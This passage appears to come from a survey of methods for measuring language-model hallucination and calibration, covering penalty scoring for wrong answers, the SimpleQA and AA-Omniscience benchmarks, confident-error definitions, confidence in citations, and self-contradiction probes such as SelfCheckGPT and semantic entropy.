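| 0.5 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −170 | −50 |

With no penalty, the model should answer everything it can. At t = 0.5, it scores the same whether it gives all 80 answers or only the confident ones, because the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right half the time. At t = 0.75, it loses 20 points by giving all 80 answers and gains 10 by giving only the confident ones. At t = 0.9, it would do better to abstain on every question, because the answers it calls 90% certain are right only 80% of the time. Its overconfidence is therefore visible in the penalized scores, without computing an ECE.

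Exams have long penalized wrong answers; India's engineering entrance exam does, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the penalty for an error, which they call an open rubric, because whether a guess is worthwhile depends on the penalty. If a benchmark uses several penalties without stating them, one model may do best at low penalties and another at high ones. If the penalties are stated, a single model could do well at all of them by changing how often it abstains.

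Kalai and colleagues tried this in 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the SimpleQA questions. They used a mathematically equivalent scoring rule that gives credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns t and an error earns 0. All four models abstained more as the threshold t rose, but not enough. At the thresholds equivalent to error penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model's score was negative with penalty scoring, and it would have done better by never answering.

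The penalty also changed which method looked best. The check described earlier, in which a model abstains if its two answers conflict, lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy somewhat. But applying a 3-point penalty to the published results gives the model a score of about −13 without the check and +34 with it. When Kalai and colleagues stated the rubric in the prompt, the check helped all four models at every penalty. With no penalty, they had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

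The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do, which varies by use. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a false weight limit for a lift. The score also counts all errors on a question equally and has no category for partly right or hedged answers. A low score may reflect poor self-knowledge or a failure to follow the instruction, and comparing the model's abstentions across several thresholds would help separate the two explanations.

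### SimpleQA

OpenAI's SimpleQA (Wei et al., 2024) records abstentions separately from errors. It has 4,326 short questions with one answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The researchers kept a question only if a second person independently gave the same answer and at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. A later check of 1,000 questions suggested that about 3% had faulty reference answers.

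In SimpleQA, a language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is graded incorrect. SimpleQA therefore measures whether a model abstains when it should, but not whether it qualifies its answers well.

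Wei and colleagues combined the grades into an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. They warned that it can still reward guessing. The formula simplifies to:

F = 2 × right answers ÷ (all questions + attempted questions)

An extra guess therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. The example model's F-score is 0.61, so it would gain by guessing on any of the 20 questions it declined to answer where its chance of being right was above 31%. Giving only its confident answers would lower its F-score to 0.53.

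In the original 2024 results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong and abstained on the rest. GPT-4o had a slightly higher F-score, 38.4 to 35.0. With a penalty of 1 point per error, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes out ahead, with −7.2 to GPT-4o's −22.6. With a penalty of 9, none of the eight models tested then would have had a positive score.

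The 2024 tests also measured calibration. When Wei and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to state their confidence as a percentage, higher percentages went with higher accuracy, but all four were overconfident. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones. Asking each question 100 times gave better calibration for o1-preview, whose answers were right about as often as they recurred. These models are now obsolete, but the comparison shows that answer frequency can be better calibrated than a stated percentage.

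Google researchers later found wrong labels, repeated questions and an uneven mix of topics in SimpleQA. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced it to 1,000 cleaner questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F-score at the time, 55.6. Yona and colleagues plotted results on this version and found that most leading models answered nearly every question. Those that made fewer errors did so by abstaining often, and no model combined high accuracy with few errors.

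### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous or easy ones. One question, reprinted in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), asks what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given".

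The models answer without search. The prompt instructs them to admit when they don't know, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". It does not specify the penalty for an error, so the rubric is only partly open by Kalai and colleagues' standard.

A grading model also recognises partly correct answers. When the reference answer is 24.8, for instance, "25" is partly correct. The main score, originally called the Omniscience Index, is:

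100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

This is the penalty rule with t = 0.5. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that always abstains gets 0. A score of 0 would have placed fourth of 36 models in November 2025, because only three had positive scores. The highest score was 4.8, from Claude 4.1 Opus.

Artificial Analysis also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. Abstentions and partly correct answers therefore count in the denominator. The example model has 25 wrong answers and 20 abstentions, so its hallucination rate is 56%. That is far above its 31% error rate among answers, although both rates count the same 25 errors.

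The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. If the example model learned the answers to the 20 questions it abstained on, it would have 75 right answers, 25 wrong ones and no abstentions. Its main score would rise from 30 to 50, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 56% to 100%. A model that always abstained would have a hallucination rate of zero. The rate helps in judging what a model does when it lacks the answer, but it is not the chance that an answer is wrong.

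Scores rose quickly after the launch. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points (The Decoder, *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*). According to Artificial Analysis, by April 2026 the highest accuracy had risen from 39% at launch to 57%, for GPT-5.5, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it for that reason alone, so its scores cannot be compared with earlier ones. On the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy. In the table, the figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

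| Model | Main score | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but when it doesn't have the answer it usually guesses, whereas Gemini 4 Carbon usually abstains or gives a partial answer. Which is better depends on the penalty for an error. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 would lead by about 9 points. It would fall behind once the penalty exceeded about half a point per error, and with a penalty of 3 it would score about 2, compared with about 45 for Gemini 4 Carbon. These figures assume that stating the penalty in the prompt wouldn't change either model's behaviour, though it might well do so.

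Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It isn't among the top three on the main score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Its low rate is due more to frequent abstention or partial answers than to unusual knowledge.

Memorisation of published questions seems to have had little effect on these scores. Across 86 models, the average difference between scores on the public and private questions was only 0.2 points.

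### Hallucination as confident error

Two 2026 papers propose that only confident errors should count as hallucinations. Yona and colleagues argue that a hedged error is a hypothesis that the user can check. Their definition would let a model keep useful answers that strict abstention would remove. In the running example, 15 of the 30 answers given at 60% confidence are right. A model that presents all 30 as uncertain keeps the 15 right answers, and under this definition the 15 wrong ones are not hallucinations. Only the 10 errors made at 90% confidence would count.

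Kim and colleagues found that researchers tend to support this distinction without applying it. Only 35% of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 hallucination detection and mitigation methods on two models. The detection methods flagged openly uncertain responses more often than confident errors. A detector can therefore appear to work well by flagging answers that already express uncertainty, while missing errors that users have no reason to doubt.

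One objection is that a model could eliminate hallucinations by hedging everything. Yona and colleagues accept that this would be useless and ask for "faithful" uncertainty, meaning that the wording should match how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. They consider this more achievable than knowing what is true, because the wording only has to reflect the model's own uncertainty. But a model could learn to imitate faithfulness, for instance by hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure. A model that repeats a popular myth every time would also be faithful if it stated the myth confidently. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and still count them as hallucinations.

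They also reply to three other criticisms:

- Users may prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues suggest hedging only the doubtful detail, such as one date or one line of code.
- Work on expressing doubt could take effort away from teaching models more facts. They regard the two as complementary and expect developers to keep adding knowledge anyway.
- Models may contain a hidden signal of truth that better tools could read. They doubt that such a signal covers every rare fact, though they think the search is worthwhile.

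The last of these disagreements is about evidence that doesn't exist yet. If someone found a signal with an AUC near 0.95, a model could abstain on most of its errors while withholding few correct answers, and the case for hedging would be much weaker.

Deciding when a response counts as confident is difficult in practice. Kim and colleagues give each question a single label after testing it under many wordings, instructions and settings. If the model never gets the question right but expresses doubt under even one of these conditions, they classify it as uncertain. A model could therefore state a falsehood without hedging to the user who asked the original question, yet not be counted as hallucinating because it hedged on another prompt. The result also depends on whether any of the instructions invites the model to say that it doesn't know.

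Hedges can also get lost when people repeat a model's answer. A student may copy a wrong date from a chatbot and leave out the "probably", so readers of the essay see the error stated as fact. It is therefore best to publish the share of confident errors alongside the total error rate, not in place of it.

### Confidence in references

All of these measures work for references if the model gives a confidence for each one. Suppose the 80 answers in the example were references, with "right" meaning that the work exists. The fabrication rate would be 31% across all references and 20% among those the model rated at 80% or higher. Under the penalty rule at t = 0.75, each fabricated reference would cancel out three real ones, and the model should leave out any reference that is less than 75% likely to exist.

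A model's confidence in a citation needs to refer to a specific claim about it. A model could reasonably be 95% sure that a paper exists, 70% sure of its year and 50% sure that it supports the sentence citing it. A single percentage for all three would be impossible to score, because a real paper cited with the wrong year would count as a success if the percentage referred to the paper's existence and a failure if it referred to the year.

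References in a bibliography also need to meet a stricter confidence threshold than a single reference given alone. A list of ten will probably include a fabrication even if each reference is 90% likely to exist. For a 90% chance that the list has no fabrications, each reference would need to be about 99% likely to exist. Penalizing the model for omitting references that the user asked for would encourage it to fill the list with references that fall below this threshold.

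Checker errors limit what calibration tests can show. Suppose a model is right on 99% of the references to which it assigns 99% confidence, and the checker wrongly flags 2% of real references. The model would appear to be right only 97% of the time, and a researcher might call it overconfident. Unverifiable references cause a similar problem, so a study could leave them out and report how many there were at each confidence level.

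The large citation experiments described earlier do not base their main results on a confidence score for each reference, though some studies come closer. Chen and colleagues accounted for abstentions, and Naboulsi's classifier used a model's internal states to tell real citations from fabricated ones. Agrawal and colleagues asked a model repeated questions about a reference, and agreement between the answers to such questions can also serve as a measure of confidence.

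A benchmark could collect confidence directly with a small change to the usual request. The prompt would ask for up to ten references, each with the percentage chance that the work exists, and would state the penalty for an invented one. Researchers could then publish the fabrication rate at several confidence thresholds and the number of real references left at each. A model that attached 95% to everything would be easy to spot, because its fabrication rate would hardly change as the threshold rose.

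## Self-contradiction probes

Researchers can use a model's repeated answers to estimate its confidence. With a self-contradiction probe, or consistency test, they can also prove, without an answer key, that some of those answers are false.

### What a contradiction proves

If two answers cannot both be true, at least one is false. Agreement doesn't show that the answers are correct, because a model can give the same wrong answer twice. A self-contradiction probe can therefore establish a minimum error rate but not a maximum.

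Suppose a researcher asks a model n questions twice each, and a share c of the n pairs conflict. The model has given 2n answers. Each of the c × n conflicting pairs contains at least one false answer, so:

share of false answers ≥ (c × n) ÷ 2n = c/2

With 100 questions and c = 40%, at least 40 of the 200 answers (20%) are false. The share of false answers could be anything from 20% to 100%. It is 20% only if every conflicting pair contains one right answer and every other pair contains two.

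More attempts at each question allow a tighter bound. Suppose a model answers a birth-year question ten times, giving 1957 four times, 1960 three times and 1955 three times. At most one of these years is right, so at least six of the ten answers are false. The c/2 rule guarantees only four false answers here, since 33 of the 45 possible pairs conflict.

### Comparing a passage with repeated samples

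A second version of a long text may leave out some of the facts in the first. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. It wrote each passage once without randomness in its word choice and 20 more times with it. The researchers then checked every sentence of the first version against the other 20. Facts that a model learned in training should recur across the versions, whereas invented details should vary.

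SelfCheckGPT tests five ways of comparing a sentence with other samples from the same model. The simplest scores the sentence by whichever of its words appears least often in the samples. Another uses an inference model, a program trained to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another. The most accurate asks ChatGPT whether each sample supports the sentence. Each "no" counts as 1 and each "yes" as 0, and the score is the average, so a sentence that 14 of the 20 samples support scores 0.3.

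This last method checks whether a sample supports the sentence, so a sample that omits a fact counts against the sentence as much as one that contradicts it. The c/2 bound doesn't apply to such a score. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) allows its judge to answer "neutral" as well as "yes" or "no", which can separate omissions from contradictions.

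Human annotators found inaccuracies in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The table shows how well three of the methods identified these sentences. The score is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are false, averaged as the method catches more of the false ones. The last column counts only wholly false sentences and excludes passages that were entirely invented.

| Method | Any false sentence | Wholly false sentence |
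|---|---|---|
| Random flagging | 73.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities (best version) | 87.5 | 38.9 |
| Rarest word | 85.6 | 41.0 |
| Inference model | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| ChatGPT as judge | 93.4 | 53.2 |

Flagging sentences at random would score 73, so the 93.4 is less impressive than it looks. On the harder task, even the best method was right only about half the time. Replacing the 20 samples with outside evidence, the opening paragraph of the subject's real Wikipedia article, hardly changed the 93.4 but raised the score on the harder task from 53.2 to 65.3. These figures are out of date, since few current models would get nearly three-quarters of their sentences wrong.

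### Asking for a second sentence

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, had models write about the same detail twice. ChatGPT first wrote a description of the computer scientist William T. Freeman that said he was born on 15 August 1955. A small program reduced that sentence to three parts (he; was born; the date) and removed the date. The researchers then gave ChatGPT the text before the sentence and asked for a new sentence to fill the gap. This time it wrote that Freeman was born in 1960.

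In a further prompt, a model had to explain whether the two sentences contradicted each other and then answer yes or no. It correctly answered yes. Freeman was born in 1957, so both sentences were false.

Asking the model to fill a gap in the prompt exposed more contradictions than asking it to rephrase its first sentence or continue the text. Rephrasing gives the model so little freedom that it will repeat the date, and continuing gives it so much that it may write about something else.

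Mündler and colleagues ran this test on four models' descriptions of 30 subjects. They triggered at least one contradiction in 15.7% of GPT-4's sentences, 17.7% of ChatGPT's, 19.0% of Llama 2 70B's and 22.9% of those by Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, so about 82% of the sentences in its contradictory pairs were false, well above the 50% minimum that a contradiction guarantees. If the same rate held in the example with c = 40%, the conflicting pairs alone would make about 33% of all answers false.

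Online sources could neither confirm nor refute the conflicting details in 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions. The probe can therefore find errors that a lookup would miss, but it can't show which sentence is right. In one example, ChatGPT placed the PlayStation 4 in the eighth generation of PlayStation consoles and then in the fourth. When the researchers had a model edit the text to remove the conflict, the model deleted the generation, although "fourth" was correct.

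The method also works on short questions. Mündler and colleagues asked two models 1,500 questions from PopQA, used ChatGPT as the judge, and checked every flagged pair by hand.

| Model | Pairs flagged | Flags that were right | Minimum share of false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 18.2% | 83.2% | 7.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.0% | 79.6% | 15.1% |

The last column applies the c/2 bound to the correct flags. When the models could also use retrieved documents, the judge flagged 12.7% of ChatGPT's pairs and 21.5% of Llama 2's. The remaining contradictions often arose when the documents were irrelevant or lacked the answer. These models are all obsolete, so their rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

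### Grouping answers by meaning

"3 July" and "July 3" are different strings but the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by measuring uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the procedure: sample several answers to a question, use an inference model to group those that mean the same, and compute the entropy of the groups. Entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread:

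entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, and so on. If all ten answers mean the same, the entropy is 0. Two groups of five give 0.69, the birth years above (four, three and three) give 1.09, and ten different answers give 2.30. A user or a program can treat high-entropy answers as doubtful.

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, which they define as "arbitrary and incorrect generations". If the model makes the same error every time, the entropy is 0 and the error falls outside that definition.

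*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) compared several detectors on answers from small Llama models. The table gives the detectors' AUC on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

| Signal | TruthfulQA, 3B model | TriviaQA, 3B model | TruthfulQA, 8B model | TriviaQA, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
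| Stated confidence | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Semantic entropy identified false answers clearly better than asking these models how confident they were, which was barely better than chance. But its AUC was about 0.70, so an editor who relied on it would throw out many true answers along with the false ones. Larger models may give different results.

### Questions about neighbouring facts

In *Illusions of Confidence?* (January 2026), Xu, Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model that knows one fact also knows related facts. One of their questions asks who was the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012 (Marcelo Viana). A language model wrote related questions about prerequisites, implications and associated topics, and the researchers kept those that passed screening and expert review. This left about eight related questions for each of the 2,000 target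 questions.

The researchers asked each target question 30 times and each neighbour 10 times, then combined the results:

score = share right on the target × (product of the shares right on the m neighbours)^(1/m)

Suppose a model is always right on the target and gets three neighbours right 100%, 90% and 40% of the time. The score is the cube root of the product of those three rates (0.36), or 0.71. Because the score counts right answers, it needs an answer key for the target and every neighbour. It is therefore not strictly a self-contradiction probe, though it addresses the same concern about relying on repetition.

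The score, which reflects a model's neighbouring knowledge, helps to predict how firmly the model will hold a correct answer. The main test used only questions that a model already answered correctly in every sample, and measured whether it kept the right answer when the prompt contained misleading material. In a pilot with Qwen3-30B, an open model, accuracy on 995 such questions fell from 100% to 33.8%. In the main test, where the misleading material included remarks attributed to other AI agents, accuracy fell to 82.4% on the 35% of questions with the highest scores and to 70.8% on the 35% with the lowest. The experiment does not show whether a low score predicts a wrong answer.

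A probe could also check whether a model's answers about related facts are compatible, which requires no answer key. If a model says that a scientist was born in 1960 and received her doctorate in 1965, at least one date is almost certainly wrong, even if the model repeats both every time. Such a test could catch some errors that repeated questioning misses, unless the model has learned a set of compatible falsehoods. Mündler and colleagues compared only sentences written for the same place in a text and left contradictions between different places to future work.

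### Asking who wrote a reference

The obvious way to check a reference with the model that produced it is to ask whether the work exists. Agrawal and colleagues call this a direct query. They tried a bare question, a question with a note that a language model had generated the reference, and a question with other references for comparison. They asked each one repeatedly and used the share of "yes" replies to measure the model's belief that the work exists. They note that the phrasing of a question can bias a chatbot towards one reply.

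An indirect query asks for a detail instead, such as the authors' names, so a model that tends to answer "yes" cannot respond by simply agreeing. Each query starts a new session, so the model cannot copy its earlier answer.

Take a made-up title, "How Small Translation Models Forget". Asked three times who wrote it, a model might answer:

- Chen and Alvarez
- Osei, Park and Lindqvist
- Chen and Novak

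At least two of these three lists must be wrong. A researcher can score the agreement between two lists by dividing the number of names they share by the number of distinct names across the two, then average the scores for all pairs. Here the overlap is 0 for the first two lists, 1/3 for the first and last, and 0 for the last two, an average of 0.11. For a famous paper such as *TruthfulQA*, a model would probably name Lin, Hilton and Evans each time, giving an average of 1. The researcher then rejects references that score below a chosen cut-off, such as 0.5.

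The model's answers in this example disagree about who wrote the work, not about whether it exists. A model may produce a real title but name different authors each time, so the check rejects a genuine reference. It may also attribute an invented title to the best-known researcher in the field every time, so the check accepts a fabricated one. This second error is a realistic worry because Zhao and colleagues' audit found that the real researchers named in unmatched references had published unusually many papers.

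Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, summarises the 2023 experiment, which tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The error rate for references was over 70% for the weakest model and under 50% for the strongest. Checks based on indirect queries cut the false discovery rate (the share of accepted references that are fabricated) by 20% to 30%. That is a useful gain for a method that consults no index, but many fabrications still got through.

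### Agreement between runs and between models

Asking for the bibliography again takes less compute than questioning a model about each entry. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser tested two filters of this kind on the ten-model audit described earlier. One keeps a title only if the same model gives it in at least two of three runs of a prompt, and the other only if several models give it in reply to the same prompt.

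| Where the title appeared | Share matched to a real work |
|---|---|
| One run of three | 28.6% |
| Two or three runs | 88.9% |
| One model | 16.5% |
| Two models | 87.4% |
| Three or more models | 95.6% |

Repetition within a prompt raised the match rate 3.1-fold, and agreement between three or more models raised it 5.8-fold. Most of the gain from agreement came from adding one other model. Both filters need only text that a researcher can collect in a few minutes.

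The gains are probably smaller in ordinary use. Some of Naser's prompts gave the model a list of candidate papers and told it to choose five, and Naser doesn't say that the agreement figures exclude these prompts. If they are included, some models agreed on a title because it was in the prompt they were all given.

The comparison also used exact title strings. If a model garbles a real title, other models are unlikely to give the same string, and it may not match the databases. Many of the references that Naser's program rejected were probably real works with garbled titles, so the filters partly select for accurately copied titles, not just for works that exist.

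A filter also discards real references. The real works in the audit were mostly famous, the kind that several models will name. A researcher looking for a little-known paper could miss it because only one model mentioned it. The published figures give the accuracy of the references the filters kept, but not the number of real works they removed.

### Errors that a model repeats

A model that has learned a misconception from many texts repeats it each time. If a model gives its possible answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that two samples conflict is 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …). That chance is 99.7% for a model that guesses a birthday evenly across the year, but only about 4% for a model that gives the popular myth 98% of the time.

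If a model gives the same answer 98% of the time, taking 20 samples raises the chance of seeing at least one different answer to about 33%, whether the usual answer is true or false. More sampling therefore measures the model's stability more precisely but doesn't show whether the stable answer is true. Rewording the question doesn't help much with myths either, as the paraphrase test on TruthfulQA showed.

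In a 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, about a third of Gemini 3 Pro's errors remained when the model had to give the same answer twice. The questions were about obscure facts, for which no popular myth exists, so a model can evidently be consistently wrong about rare facts too.

In Deng and colleagues' results, the AUC of semantic entropy was only about a point lower on TruthfulQA than on ordinary trivia. The gap should be much larger if errors on TruthfulQA were mostly well-learned myths, so many of the small models' errors there may be unstable guesses. Larger models might repeat more of the myths, but these results cover only the two small models.

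Comparing different models can expose an error that only one of them makes, but only to the extent that their errors are independent. Three models that are each wrong on 10% of questions would all be wrong together on 0.1% if their errors were unrelated. If all three had learned the same falsehoods, they would give the same wrong answers on the full 10%.

Real models fall between these extremes. For most pairs of models in Naser's audit, 15% to 25% of the titles that either model gave came from both. For GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which come from the same family, the figure was 54%. Agreement between models from the same family is weaker evidence than agreement between models from different developers. But models from different developers also train on much of the same web text, and in 2021 GPT-3 and the separately trained GPT-J did badly on the same myths.

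References can have the same problem. A model that learned the wrong title of *AugMix* from papers that copied the error could repeat it in every run, and so could other models.

### False alarms

Different answers do not always contradict each other. Someone who asks when John Smith was born may get two dates that are each right for a different John Smith. The answer to a question about the current prime minister can change after an election, so Xu and colleagues left out facts that change over time. "1957" and "August 1957" differ only in detail. Sources may also disagree, as they do about Mother Teresa's birth date, and a model that gives each date once may have learned both.

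The c/2 bound fails in all of these cases because it holds only if every conflicting pair contains a falsehood. A researcher can reduce the problem by naming the person more fully, fixing a date and specifying how exact the answer should be. Having someone read a sample of the conflicts also helps.

The judge can make mistakes even when the question is clear. Mündler and colleagues compared four models as judges of ChatGPT's sentences:

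| Judge | Flags that were right | Contradictions found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3% | 82.1% |
| ChatGPT | 84.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 95.3% | 45.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 90.0% | 25.1% |

If the judge misses a contradiction, the lower bound on the error rate is smaller than it could be but still valid. A false flag can push the bound above the true error rate. For example, if a judge flags 40% of pairs and only 84% of its flags are right, the share of real conflicts is about 34%, and the bound falls from 20% to 17%.

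False flags matter more as models improve. If each sentence counts as one pair, ChatGPT's results as a judge imply that it wrongly flagged about 3.4% of the pairs that did not conflict. If a model contradicted itself in only 2% of pairs, the same judge would raise about two false flags for every real contradiction. Judges have probably also improved since 2023, but a study that relies on one needs to measure its accuracy on the models it tests.

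### What the probe adds to accuracy and calibration

Unlike tests of accuracy and calibration, a self-contradiction probe can cover questions that nobody has answered yet or facts so rare that checking them would take hours.

The probe can also test a published accuracy score. By the same bound, a model with accuracy a can contradict itself in at most 2 × (1 − a) of pairs, which is 10% for a model that is right 95% of the time. Suppose a developer reports 95% on a public benchmark, but the model contradicts itself on 30% of new questions of the same kind. Its accuracy on the new questions can't be above 85%. The benchmark may have been easier, or the model may have memorised the benchmark's answers.

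Self-contradiction probes overlap heavily with confidence measures that also rely on repeated answers. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) lists *SelfCheckGPT* under consistency and semantic entropy under uncertainty, but both methods use several answers to one prompt. If a model answers 1957 in four out of ten attempts, its sample-based confidence in 1957 is 40%. A low consistency score and a high entropy calculated from those same ten answers would not be separate evidence that the model is unsure.

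Researchers can draw different conclusions from the two measures. Treating 40% as the chance that 1957 is right is a prediction, and testing it takes many questions and an answer key. But a researcher can tell from the ten answers alone that at least six are false. A model can also do well on one measure and badly on the other. The birthday guesser, for example, is well calibrated but contradicts itself almost every time.

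A developer could reduce contradictions without improving the model. With randomness turned off, a model will usually give the same answer to the same prompt, right or wrong. Having the model decline more questions would also lower the count. A published contradiction rate is therefore hard to interpret without the randomness setting, the number of attempts per question, the share of questions answered and the accuracy of the judge.
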